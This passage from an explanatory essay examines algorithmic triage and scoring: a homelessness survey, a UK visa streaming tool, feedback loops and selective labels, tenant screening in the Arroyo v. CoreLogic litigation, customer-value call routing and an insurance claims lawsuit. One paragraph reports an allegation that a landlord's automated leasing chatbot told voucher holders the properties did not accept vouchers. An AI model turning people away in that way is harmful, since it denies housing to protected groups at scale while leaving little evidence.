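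According to the Alliance, at least three studies found racial disparities. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (C4 Innovations, 2019) examined data from several communities and concluded that use of the survey "unfairly favors white people over people of color". This finding helped persuade Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, to drop the survey. The county's *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* also mentions feedback from staff and a concern that the questions were needlessly traumatic. A difference in average scores alone wouldn't prove bias, because two groups can differ in their needs. To prove bias, researchers would need a separate measure of need, like the blood test results Obermeyer and colleagues had.

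OrgCode agrees with critics that nobody designed the survey with racial or gender equity in mind, and says that answers depend on safety, rapport, and where and when the interview takes place. But it objects that researchers blamed the survey for decisions it was never meant to make. The survey's name includes "Decision Assistance Tool", and the score was supposed to be one piece of information among several, followed by a full assessment. Communities had relied on the score alone. OrgCode had also let anyone download the survey for free without requiring training, which it now thinks may have been a mistake.

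OrgCode is right that communities, not the survey, turned the score into a decision. But it also says the survey was meant partly to identify the "most vulnerable" so that they would be served first. When most people on a list will never get a home, their order on the list largely determines who does. The full assessment would have protected people only if those with low scores got one too.

OrgCode's point about what came before the survey is harder to answer. Communities had been giving out housing on a first-come basis, by luck, or as a reward for good behaviour, and the survey may well have been an improvement. OrgCode also says its advisers repeatedly warned that adding race or gender to the triage criteria would break fair housing law. If that advice was right, communities can't correct a racial gap by adding points and have to change what they measure instead.

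In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* called for an end to the survey but advised communities to keep using it for another year or two. So many communities had built it into their procedures that stopping too quickly might bring the system "to a grinding halt". A tool that only assisted decisions would have been easier to remove. OrgCode later stopped developing the survey and said it would support the third and last version only until 2022.

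No single tool replaced the VI-SPDAT. In Wisconsin, the Racine CoC (2023) (a "continuum of care", the local body that coordinates homelessness services) replaced three versions of it with an assessment that has a maximum of 103 points. A longer scale means fewer ties, but the answers are still self-reported and are checked only when someone enters a housing project. From March 2020 to May 2023, Los Angeles worked on a project to reduce bias in its triage tools, described in USC's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). LEO, a poverty research lab at the University of Notre Dame, is studying whether a simpler tool changes who gets supportive housing and makes access more equal. Researchers have also tried using language models to rank homeless households.

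### Red, amber and green visa applications

Euronews (2020) reported that from at least 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate the risk of every entry visa application as red, amber or green. An official then decided the application. Nationality affected the rating. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of countries it considered more likely to be a risk, but refused to name them. The public knew little else about how the tool worked, and did not know exactly which outcome "risk" stood for.

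The Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated work. Its lawyers used the same language when they withdrew it, promising in a letter quoted by Statewatch to redesign "the way in which visa applications are allocated". Officials can't examine every bank statement in every application, so it makes sense to spend more time on the doubtful ones.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, argued that the tool did more than this. The charity took the Home Office to court in June 2020 with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers acted for JCWI, says people with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores. Officials then examined their applications more closely and more sceptically, took longer over them, and were much more likely to refuse them.

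These accounts are compatible. An official can make every decision while a colour on the screen determines how hard she looks for a reason to refuse. The extra time also matters when an applicant needs the visa by a fixed date, such as for a wedding or the start of term. But a higher refusal rate for red applications may be partly or wholly because they were weaker to begin with. The Home Office could have measured the label's effect by giving officials the same files with different colours. Without that test, the claimants' evidence makes it likely that the label had an effect, but we can't tell how large it was.

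No court resolved the dispute. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that JCWI argued the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it did so from 7 August. The department denied discrimination and said it had already been reviewing the tool. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) describes the change as a suspension.

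The Home Office promised to replace the tool with an interim process, assess that process's effects on equality and data protection, and complete a full redesign by 30 October 2020. Any successor would still have to sort applications, and removing the colours would not help an applicant whose nationality still led to a longer and more suspicious examination. Whether the redesign made a difference to applicants depends on how refusal rates and waiting times changed for similar applicants of different nationalities.

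### How refusals become evidence of risk

Computer Weekly reported that campaigners also accused the streaming tool of "racist feedback loops". In a feedback loop, a rating affects what officials do, and the results become the data for the next rating.

Imagine a visa office that gets 1,000 applications a year from each of two countries, A and B. In each country, 100 of the applicants would break the terms of a visa and 900 would not. Officials can check an application quickly or intensively:

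- If all 1,000 applications from a country get a quick check, officials refuse 50, made up of 40 of the 100 rule-breakers and 10 of the 900 others.
- If all 1,000 get an intensive check, officials refuse 150, made up of 80 rule-breakers and 70 of the others.

In the first year, every application gets a quick check, and by chance officials refuse 60 from country A and 40 from country B. After that, they have time for 1,000 intensive checks a year, and they use the previous year's refusals to decide how to allocate them. They could give all the checks to the country with more refusals, or divide them in proportion to refusals.

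| Year | Refusals if all intensive checks go to the "riskier" country | Refusals if checks are in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| First | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| Second | A 150, B 50 | A 110, B 90 |
| Third | A 150, B 50 | A 105, B 95 |

Under the first rule, A keeps its high-risk rating permanently because of a chance difference of 20 refusals. The office's records seem to confirm the rating, since A has three times as many refusals as B every year. Officials refuse 7.8% of honest applicants from A (70 of 900), compared with 1.1% of those from B, a label effect of nearly seven percentage points.

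Under the second, proportional rule, A gets 600 intensive checks in the second year, which lead to 90 refusals, and 400 quick ones, which lead to 20. B gets 400 intensive checks, which lead to 60 refusals, and 600 quick ones, which lead to 30. The gap in refusals is still 20, but it then halves each year and soon disappears, so a loop doesn't always make an early error permanent. Here the all-or-nothing rule causes the damage, and a system that gives each colour its own level of scrutiny is closer to that rule than to the proportional one.

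The example assumes that the two countries are equally risky. If A's applicants broke the rules more often, A would also keep a high rating, so a persistent red rating doesn't prove there is a loop. The office can test for one by checking a random sample from each country equally closely and basing the ratings on that sample alone. In the example, officials would refuse about 15% of the sample from each country, and A would lose its red rating.

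### People turned away leave no outcome

Visa refusals are recorded, but nobody learns what the refused applicants would have done with a visa. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where "label" means the outcome a model learns from, not an operational label like "red". The labels are selective because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes could be observed.

If officials refuse 60 of 100 red applications and grant 40, and two of the 40 visitors overstay, the overstay rate among those admitted is 5%. The data don't show what the rate would have been if officials had admitted all 100. It could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 60 would have overstayed, to 62%, if all of them would have. An analyst who assumes that the 40 are typical will report 5%, while one who counts each refusal as a bad outcome will report 62%.

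Because of the missing outcomes, the office also never learns which people it was wrong to refuse, though it eventually learns of some it was wrong to admit. Reviews of past cases will therefore show only where more caution would have helped, so the office will tend to become stricter even if it is already too strict.

The problem is widespread. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and financial auditing. It also affects the better target in the Obermeyer study, the count of chronic conditions. That count is closer to illness than cost is, but a condition is recorded only if a doctor has looked for it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes but without health insurance are undiagnosed,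 compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses will underestimate the risk for both groups, especially the uninsured. If a clinic then uses the model to choose whom to test, it will test too few uninsured people, and their diabetes will be missing from the next model's data.

One remedy is to measure the outcome for everyone in a study group, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared a model trained on recorded diabetes diagnoses with one trained on blood test results. Each model selected 10% of the participants for testing. Among non-white participants who had diabetes but no diagnosis, the first model found 32% and the second found 89%. The second model did so by selecting 74% of all non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of those it selected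 had diabetes. That many negative results may be acceptable for a cheap blood test, but they wouldn't be for an intrusive investigation. Part of the difference between the models may come from the blood test, which can give higher readings for South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar level.

Offices that can't measure everyone can decide some cases at random. A visa office could admit a random few of the applicants it would narrowly have refused and see how many overstay, though it would have to accept that some will. A housing office would give up much less. If 30 people have almost the same score and there are ten homes, drawing lots among them sacrifices very little, because a score that changes with the interviewer is too imprecise to rank them. The office can then compare the ten who got homes with the 20 who didn't, if somebody keeps in touch with the 20.

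## How did a screening flag come to decide who gets a home?

Private landlords in the United States commonly buy a report on each applicant from a screening company. Some reports list court records and debts in full, some turn them into a score, and some show little more than a short message such as "Record(s) Found". One family's lawsuit over that message lasted nearly eight years. The judges described in unusual detail how the message worked, mainly in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), which followed a ten-day trial, and in a federal appeals court ruling, the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (20 February 2026).

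### Fourteen months for a shoplifting charge

An accident in July 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was well enough to leave his nursing home. His mother, Carmen Arroyo, asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so he could live with her. A court had also put her in charge of his affairs as his conservator. The building's manager, WinnResidential, which ran over 120,000 homes nationwide, required a background check on Mikhail first.

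WinnResidential checked criminal records with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE filters records by limits the landlord sets and does not predict how an applicant will behave as a tenant. The landlord fills in a grid with a row for each of 36 types of offence and columns for felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. Each cell holds a limit in years, up to 99 for convictions and seven for charges. When staff enter an applicant's name, date of birth and address, the software searches about half a billion records and flags any match that falls within the landlord's limits.

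On 26 April 2016 the on-site property manager entered Mikhail's details. The credit check came back as "Accept with Conditions" and the criminal check as "Record(s) Found". The results included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and then to follow the building's own screening policies. The manager couldn't check the records because WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff. She told Carmen that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

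WinnResidential had also prepared a formal letter, which the Arroyos never received. According to the letter, CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not explain it. When Carmen asked CoreLogic for the file, its staff wanted a power of attorney, which Mikhail no longer had the mental capacity to give. In November they agreed to accept a copy of her conservatorship certificate if it showed the court's seal, but the copy she sent did not.

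In December, after the non-profit Connecticut Fair Housing Center took up her case, Carmen learned from WinnResidential that it had refused Mikhail because of a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from the year before his accident. She sent his medical history to the court there, and in April 2017 she heard that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential accepted him only on 23 June, 14 months after the refusal and ten days after a hearing at Connecticut's human rights commission. In August, WinnResidential and the building's owner agreed to pay $50,000 and train their staff in fair housing law.

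The screening flag almost entirely determined the outcome of Mikhail's application, regardless of who was legally responsible for it. His credit result was good enough for a conditional acceptance, and WinnResidential gave no reason other than the flag for turning him down.

### How the check dropped out

CoreLogic had designed the process to include a human check. Every user could see the full records unless the landlord unticked a box in the settings. CoreLogic also trained landlords to choose someone to receive the records.

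WinnResidential unticked the box for its on-site staff. An executive said at the trial that personal interests, such as leasing commissions, might influence these staff, and that the decision belonged with someone more senior. This is a sensible precaution, and the trial judge added that a landlord might also want to protect applicants' privacy or leave the assessment to trained people. But it works only if a senior person looks at the record. In the Arroyo case, the employee instructed to verify couldn't do so, and she treated the flag as the answer. When the state commission later asked about the refusal, WinnResidential replied that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and trusted CoreLogic's results, although its executives had access to the full report.

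The settings also did not follow new federal guidance. On 4 April 2016, the federal housing department advised landlords that they could not justify excluding people because of arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed this guidance to its customers on 15 April, and a WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. On 26 April, a charge without a conviction still triggered the flag.

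The flag was called "Record(s) Found", but much of the wording around it was about decisions. The settings page had the heading "Manage Criminal Acceptance Decisions", and the flag appeared in a section of the report called "Lease Decision". The words "disqualifying records were found" appeared further down. In a sales document from August 2015, CoreLogic promised landlords that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff".

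The trial court gave this wording little weight because the judge found that many of the materials using "decline" were old, and that the flag itself, unlike the credit result beside it, did not use the word. That is a fair reading of the flag, but the sales document was only eight months old when Mikhail applied. A regional manager at WinnResidential also testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified. The judge did not find him credible, because he remembered almost nothing about the case and a more senior executive had contradicted him. It made sense for the legal question to turn on what a reasonable landlord would think, but an applicant's chances depend on what the staff actually think, even if they are wrong.

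### Why the screening company won

The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, national origin or other protected traits. Carmen Arroyo claimed that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. Courts examine such a claim in three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a practice caused a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that need. Arroyo's claim failed at the first step, so the judges never decided whether WinnResidential's settings were discriminatory or justified.

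The trial court had first asked whether the Act applied to CoreLogic at all. The Second Circuit rejected that approach. The Act does not exempt any type of defendant, and courts have applied it to banks, local governments and estate agents. A screening company can therefore be liable, but only if it was the proximate cause of the refusal, meaning that the harm followed directly from what the company did and was not merely foreseeable.

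The judges thought too many of the landlord's own choices lay between CoreLogic's product and the refusal. WinnResidential chose which records counted, who could see them and what message appeared, then decided whether to investigate and whether to refuse. The appeals court was also reviewing a finding of fact, which it could overturn only for a clear error. A court could therefore still reach a different result against a company that plays a larger part in the decision.

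Carmen Arroyo's lawyers raised four objections:

- **CrimSAFE made housing harder to get.** The judges answered that many things do, and that the Act doesn't cover every indirect effect. There has to be some such limit, or a court that publishes its records could be liable for what landlords do with them. But the number of steps depends on where one starts counting. There were several between the sale of CrimSAFE and the refusal, but only one, the property manager's response, between the flag and the refusal.
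- **CoreLogic could have left out charges without convictions.** Federal law allows companies to report such charges for seven years, and the judges would not hold CoreLogic liable for supplying information that it could lawfully supply.
- **CoreLogic kept the records from on-site staff.** This was wrong on the facts, since WinnResidential had changed the default.
- **The property manager was a "cat's paw".** In employment law, a company can be liable if a biased supervisor's report leads an unsuspecting executive to dismiss someone. The judges held that this applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for somebody else's bias. The property manager does look like a conduit, but for her own employer's criteria, not CoreLogic's.

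The federal government supported the appeal in November 2023, though it has since retreated from enforcing disparate impact. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* compared screening with home insurance. Courts have held that an insurer can make a house unavailable by refusing cover, because lenders won't give a mortgage without it, even though a lender could waive the requirement. The department argued that a clean screening report has likewise become a condition of getting a home. The comparison is weaker for CrimSAFE than for some other products, because an insurer applies its own standards and CrimSAFE applied the landlord's. The brief also describes CrimSAFE as recommending "accept" or "decline", but the trial finding it cites concerned older forms, and Mikhail's report had no such recommendation for the criminal check.

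A better argument in the brief is about the 36 offence types, which CoreLogic defined. Earlier in the case, the trial judge noted that one type combined vandalism with certain traffic accidents, so a landlord could not filter for vandals without also flagging people who had been in those accidents. Here the company's own choice determined who got a flag. But this doesn't help explain what happened to Mikhail, whose record was for theft.

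The U.S. Department of Justice also suggested looking at how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's results and how other landlords used them. Doing so would come close to measuring the label effect. In 2018 WinnResidential's settings flagged 762 searches, or 2.2% of applicants, but neither ruling gives the number of flagged applicants who got a home anyway.

### Do landlords follow the machine?

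A commission error is a form of automation bias in which people act on a machine's advice despite having good information against it. The property manager in the Arroyo case didn't quite make this error, because she had no other information. To find out whether landlords check a screening result when they can, a researcher has to give them other information to compare it with.

In *Which Information Matters* (So, 2022), 209 people who said they were landlords each judged 25 invented applicants, all with fair credit and no names. The participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Five applicants had clean records, ten had less serious records, such as an arrest or a dismissed eviction case, and ten had more serious ones, such as a felony conviction or an eviction order. The landlords could accept an applicant, accept with a security deposit of up to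 three months' rent, or refuse.

The landlords saw the records in one of three formats. Sixty-five saw only a flag, modelled on CrimSAFE. Another 73 saw a risk score of low, medium or high, and had to open a link to read the details. The other 71 saw the details without a score. So reports odds ratios, which convert to the following acceptance rates, with or without a deposit.

| What the landlord saw | Clean record | Less serious record | More serious record |
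|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Risk score, details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |
| Full details, no score | 95% | 72% | 60% |

In the first row's format, only the flag systematically distinguished the applicants, so the difference of about 18 percentage points is the label effect of a bare flag. Most of these landlords accepted most flagged applicants, so a flag doesn't inevitably lead to a refusal. At WinnResidential, the flag was based on criteria the company had chosen as grounds for declining people, so staff had more reason to treat it as final.

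Scores had a larger effect. Among applicants with more serious records, landlords accepted 39% when they saw a "high" score and 60% when they saw the details instead. For less serious records, the rates were 62% and 72%. The study concludes that landlords showed automation bias. It also reports that a medium score went with an additional 65% fall in the odds of acceptance, which doesn't mean that acceptances fell by 65%. The figure compares the drop in odds between clean and less serious records when landlords saw scores with the same drop when they saw only flags. The acceptance rate for less serious records was 12 percentage points lower with a score than with a flag.

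Some of this may have been good judgement. A landlord who sees "high" knows that the record is among the worse ones, and so has more reason to refuse than one who sees only a flag, which could mean an arrest or a felony conviction. The comparison with full details is more telling, because those landlords also knew how serious the record was and still accepted more people. However, So tested statistically whether each format differed from the flag, not whether the two differed from each other. It is also unclear whether the landlords who saw scores ignored the details or read them and gave the score more weight.

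The experiment gives a reason to doubt that letting staff see the records would solve the problem. Landlords accepted 74% of applicants whose eviction case was unresolved, dismissed or settled, whether they saw only a flag or the full details. Landlords who saw the details accepted 68% of applicants with an eviction order, which was not significantly lower. In written answers, about half said they rejected any eviction record or treated all such records alike. One wrote that "it doesn't matter how long ago or how the case was disposed". Yet many eviction filings do not lead to eviction. Only 5.5% of those made in Washington, DC, in 2018 did, according to a finding cited by So.

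Landlords drew more distinctions between criminal records, and 60% said they considered details such as the type of charge or whether there had been a conviction. Mikhail might have benefited if the property manager had seen that his record was a single shoplifting charge, but the experiment doesn't show that she would have accepted him.

The participants had no property at stake, and So could not confirm that they were landlords. They had to spend at least a minute on each report, which may be longer than a busy leasing office would spend. About 87% managed ten homes or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about a company like WinnResidential. The study did not test So's expectation that large landlords rely on scores even more because they need quick and uniform procedures.

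### What landlords and tenants' lawyers report

Two surveys of real practice come from advocacy groups that want stricter rules for tenant screening. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), produced with So, drew on answers from more than 400 landlords and 1,000 renters in California. About 38% of the landlords received only a score or a recommendation, without the underlying records. When asked how they used scores and recommendations, 37% said they followed them, while 60% said they reviewed each one individually.

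Judging by these figures, it seems common for someone to act on a result with no record to check, as in the Arroyo case. The figures don't measure how often a score changes the outcome, because a landlord who follows a recommendation may have made the same decision without it. TechEquity suggests that as many as 2.2 million California households could be assessed in ways that break the Fair Housing Act. It gets this number by applying the 37% to all 5.9 million renter households in the state. This calculation gives a landlord with two homes the same weight as one with two thousand, and assumes that following a recommendation is unlawful in itself.

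When asked which company had screened them, only 3% of renters named a screening company, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. People have a legal right to see and correct their report, but that right is hard to use if they don't know who wrote it. Carmen Arroyo knew which company to ask and still spent months trying to get the file.

The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that litigates for low-income consumers, surveyed lawyers, advocates and counsellors who help renters. Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff (2023) report in *Digital Denials* that 46% of respondents said private landlords rarely or never looked at the information behind a screening result, and a third said the same of subsidised housing. Most respondents (86%) had seen landlords ignore a dispute and reject the renter, and 54% had seen a dismissed, dropped or overturned charge make it harder for someone to rent.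 Nearly half said private landlords rarely or never sent the notice the law requires when a report leads to a refusal.

People who help renters mostly meet those whose applications went wrong, so their answers can't show how often landlords in general behave this way. The answers are better evidence that the safeguards fail in a variety of cases. The Arroyos' missing letter, for example, was apparently not a rare accident.

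### From a filter to a score

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions later became SafeRent Solutions, which had to defend a different kind of product in *Louis v. SafeRent*, a Massachusetts case. The SafeRent score combines an applicant's credit history, other debts and further data into one number. According to Wu and colleagues, whose organisation helped bring the case, the main claim was that Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers got disproportionately low scores, partly because these groups have lower credit scores on average, and that SafeRent then told landlords whether to approve them.

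A voucher is a public subsidy that pays most of a tenant's rent, so a voucher holder who has missed credit card payments may still be a safe tenant. A score based on her debts can rank her below a tenant without a voucher who is more likely to fall behind on rent. As with the health-risk score that predicted cost, the problem starts with what the score measures, which here is debt rather than the risk of unpaid rent.

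In 2023 the court refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims. SafeRent then settled without admitting fault, and a judge approved the terms in November 2024. The company agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop giving landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless outside experts validate a score for them. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

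Responsibility for a refusal falls differently with a filter than with a score. CrimSAFE was a filter, and WinnResidential could have read its own grid to find out exactly why Mikhail was flagged. With a score, the company that built it chooses the data and the weights, and a landlord who sees only the number can't tell which debt or record lowered it. The Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic partly because the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic". That reason would be much weaker for a proprietary score, including one from a language model. But the landlord still makes the final choice, so the company could argue that it did not directly cause a refusal.

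### Turned away before applying

Some people never get as far as a screening report. Many landlords now use chatbots for routine tasks such as answering enquiries and booking viewings. In 2023 Open Communities, a fair housing organisation near Chicago, sued the property manager Harbor Group Management and a software company, PERQ. Open Communities alleged that an automated leasing agent told people who asked about using housing vouchers that the properties did not accept them. It argued that this had a disparate impact on Black renters, who are more likely to hold vouchers. The parties settled in 2024.

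If the allegation was right, the chatbot was applying a policy that a human agent could also have applied. But a chatbot can give the same answer to every enquiry at any hour, so a single unlawful instruction can reach many more people. It also leaves less evidence than a screening report. Someone who gives up after a chat never applies, so the landlord has no refusal to record, and the share of applicants with vouchers who get a home may look normal. Testers can detect the problem cheaply with a paired test, in which they send two enquiries that are identical except that one mentions a voucher, and compare the replies.

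### The case for standardised screening

Screening companies argue that their products make landlords more consistent. CoreLogic advertised CrimSAFE as a way to apply the same criteria to everyone, comply with fair housing law, save staff time and keep residents safe. Landlords' unaided judgment can be worse. In research cited by So, small landlords relied on gut feeling, judged applicants by the cleanliness of their children, and openly associated certain races with bad tenants. A written rule at least gives a rejected applicant something specific to challenge.

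A filter can also help people with minor records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut heard that, in one group of applicants, CoreLogic's unfiltered product reported a criminal record for 14% and CrimSAFE for 6%. The other 8% passed the criminal check automatically, and staff never saw records that might have led them to reject those applicants. This is an advantage over giving every landlord the full list. The figures don't show that CrimSAFE is better than no criminal check, or that the remaining 6% were worse tenants.

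The benefit also depends on the criteria. A rule that excludes people for unproven charges, if applied consistently, will exclude even those whom a sympathetic manager would have accepted. When landlords asked how many years to enter in the grid, CoreLogic's staff told them what other customers had chosen and left the decision to them. Landlords could therefore copy each other's limits without anyone having tested whether those limits identified bad tenants.

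There is little public evidence about whether screening predicts how tenants behave. Wu and colleagues say there is no evidence that tenant scores are predictive, and that research has not established that criminal records predict success as a tenant. Ordinary credit scores are built to predict late loan payments, which may or may not correlate with late rent. Federal rules require lenders' scoring systems to be statistically sound, and bank regulators check them, but tenant scores have no equivalent supervision. TransUnion, a major credit bureau, says it based its tenant score on more than 500,000 resident records, so some companies may have good unpublished evidence, but their customers and the people they score can't check it.

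Even a company with good data has the selective labels problem, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have behaved as a tenant. A large landlord could find out by accepting a random half of the applicants whose only flag is for a charge without a conviction. If these tenants paid their rent as reliably as tenants with no flag, and their neighbours complained no more often, the landlord could stop flagging such charges.

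## Who gets help when companies score customers and claims?

A landlord usually screens an applicant once, but a phone company or a shop deals with the same customer for years and can reassess her after every purchase, return and complaint. Many companies sum up that assessment in one number, customer lifetime value, which estimates the profit a customer will bring for as long as she stays. Some also use it to decide whose call to answer first.

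### How the score works

A simple version of customer lifetime value (CLV) needs three quantities:

- m is the yearly profit from the customer.
- r is the chance that she stays for another year.
- d is the discount rate, which makes future money count for less than money today.

A dollar of profit expected next year is worth r/(1 + d) today, a dollar the year after is worth the square of that, and so on. If m and r never change, the whole series adds up to

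CLV = m × (1 + d)/(1 + d − r).

Priya and Tom are two invented customers with the same phone plan. Each brings in $240 a year before the cost of support. Priya never calls support. Tom calls eight times a year because his line has a fault that nobody has fixed, and each call costs the company $15. He is also more likely to leave. The discount rate is 10%.

| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before support | $240 | $240 |
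| Cost of support calls | $0 | $120 |
| Chance of staying another year | 90% | 60% |
| Customer lifetime value | $1,320 | $264 |

Tom's score is a fifth of Priya's, and the only reason is the fault on his line.

When Priya and Tom call, software matches their phone numbers to their accounts and looks up their scores. It can put Priya in a fast queue and Tom in a slow one, where waits grow steeply as the call centre gets busier. It can also send Priya to an experienced agent who can waive a fee, and Tom to an agent in their first month.

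The score also affects who gets an offer to stay. Suppose Priya and Tom both call to cancel, and a $100 credit would make either of them ten percentage points more likely to stay. Offering it to Priya is worth 10% of $1,320, or $132, to the company, which is more than the credit costs. Offering it to Tom is worth only about $26, so the company lets him leave without one.

That calculation is correct but leaves out the effect of the repair. If fixing the line made Tom as loyal and as quiet as Priya, his value would rise by $1,056, far more than a technician's visit costs. CLV is a forecast of profit, but the company is using it to estimate how much answering a call would achieve. A long hold can also make the forecast come true. If waiting cuts Tom's chance of staying from 60% to 50%, his value drops to $220, which gives the company slightly more reason to make him wait next time.

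### What companies have admitted

Most of the public evidence that companies use scores to prioritise customers comes from a 2018 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Smart Customer Service's *Are Companies Using 'Customer Scores' to Prioritize Callers for Service?* summarises. Clothing, car, travel, telecoms and credit card companies scored their customers. At a typical clothing company the scores ran from about $8 to over $200, and people with higher scores got faster service when they called. Besides spending, most models used how often people returned goods, where they lived, when they shopped, and their education and marital status.

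Companies and their advisers defended the practice openly. "Not all customers deserve a company's best efforts," the marketing professor Peter Fader told the newspaper. An executive at Opera Solutions, an analytics firm, argued that a valuable customer who suffers a real disruption and never complains should get compensation sooner than someone who keeps calling. News4Jax's *Bad customer service?* (2018) said that callers who rarely pay full price and often complain will probably wait longer.

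It is unclear how much longer customers with low scores wait. The phone company Sprint told the Journal that it routed calls mainly by the reason for the call, and that lifetime value was "one of many ways" it guided its dealings with customers. At a company like that, a low score could add a few seconds to the wait at quiet times. The score might matter more for people trying to cancel, because the Journal also found that it could affect the offers they got, according to KnowTechie's *If you often find yourself stuck on hold with customer service*.

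Newer evidence is indirect. Forrester's *Marketers Must Shift Their Understanding Of Customer Value To Be Forward-Looking* (2024), a study that the marketing software company Zeta paid for, found that most marketers track lifetime value but fewer than half actively apply it to their strategy. This finding covers only marketing, and a company could use the score in its call centre but not in its advertising, or the reverse. *The Measurement Crisis Holding Customer Service Back* (DeBois, 2025) describes customer service departments moving from measuring their work by "cost per contact" to measuring it by "customer lifetime value per interaction". A department that has to raise this number has a reason to spend its time on customers who already score highly, although it could also raise the number by fixing Tom's line.

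An emergency department can justify its priorities by urgency, but a company that puts profitable customers first needs other arguments. It can argue that nobody objects when an airline sells faster boarding, and that it may have to charge everyone more if it assigns its best agents to people who are about to leave anyway. The airline comparison works only if customers can see the terms. A traveller knows what priority boarding costs and can decline it, but Tom doesn't know that he has a score, or that calling about the fault lowers it.

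### Cable One and the low credit scores

The American cable company Cable One began putting its television customers through a "very rigorous" credit scoring process in 2013, according to StreamTV Insider's *Cable One using FICO scores to qualify video customers, Might says*. FICO scores are the most common American credit scores. "We don't turn people away," chief executive Thomas Might told an investor conference in May 2016, but technicians weren't going to "spend 15 minutes setting up an iPhone app" for a customer with a low score. Bad debt had fallen 70% since the company began screening its customers better.

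Cable One then wrote to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates cable companies, to correct this impression. Its chief operating officer, Julie Laulis, said the press had "conflated" two programmes. The first was a credit check, which Cable One ran only when someone signed up and only with their consent. It affected the deposit, installation charge and any introductory offers. The second, called Lifetime Value, determined perks and service levels after sign-up. It didn't use credit scores, and any customer could reach the top level by paying their bills on time. Stop the Cap! (2016), a blog critical of the cable industry, had quoted the letter by the end of June.

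The two accounts conflict on whether a low credit score meant less of a technician's time. The remark about the iPhone app is a direct quotation, but the reporter supplied the link to a low credit score, so the mix-up that Laulis described could have happened there. But Might was also quoted directly as saying that credit scoring had become "a really good test" of where bad debt came from, and StreamTV Insider noted that Cable One never asked for a correction to the article. Settling the matter would require comparing the service that Cable One gave to customers with equally good payment records but different credit scores.

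In its letter to its regulator, Cable One confirmed that it ranked existing customers by their value and gave better service to those at the top. It disputed only the claim about what went into the ranking. A score based on bills paid to the company is fairer than one based on debts to others, and it gives customers a way to improve their position. But late payers often have low credit scores too, so many of the same households could have ended up at the bottom under either system.

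Customers who disliked their treatment could at least leave. Cable One had lost about half its television customers since it changed its strategy. By Might's count, two-thirds of them went to rivals such as DirecTV.

### "High touch" insurance claims

Homeowners can't switch insurers to get storm damage paid for, because only the company that already covers the house will pay for the roof. In December 2022, Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, over how it sorts storm damage claims. Riian Wynn joined the case in March 2023. Both are Black homeowners in Illinois. No court has decided whether their allegations are true.

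Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that software makes the first assessment of every claim, predicting whether it might be fraudulent or complex and sorting it into one of three classes. State Farm pays "no touch" and "low touch" claims at once or nearly so, while "high touch" claims get extra scrutiny and take much longer. These would be purely operational labels, since they describe how much work a claim makes for staff, not whether to pay it. According to the complaint, the tools rely on data that correlate with race or on records of past bias, so they flag more claims from Black homeowners, and staff then treat people whose claims are flagged with more suspicion and less courtesy.

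The plaintiffs made the central allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet prove. They inferred how the system worked from public statements by State Farm and its suppliers. One supplier, Duck Creek Technologies, sells software for "high-touch to no-touch claim handling" and named State Farm among its largest customers in 2019. That makes the allegation plausible, but State Farm may not have used every feature of the software.

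Wynn's own claim resembles an unplanned paired test. On 6 March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off a row of four townhouses in Evanston, including hers. She and a white neighbour in an adjoining house, also insured by State Farm, filed claims the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, State Farm asked Wynn for documents, estimates and inspections that it didn't ask of the neighbour, took about three months longer to handle her claim, and covered less of the cost. Wynn counted at least 50 interactions with staff over more than eight months. A single pair can't rule out chance or a difference between the houses that only an adjuster would notice.

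### What the survey can show

For broader evidence, the complaint relies on a 2021 YouGov survey of State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

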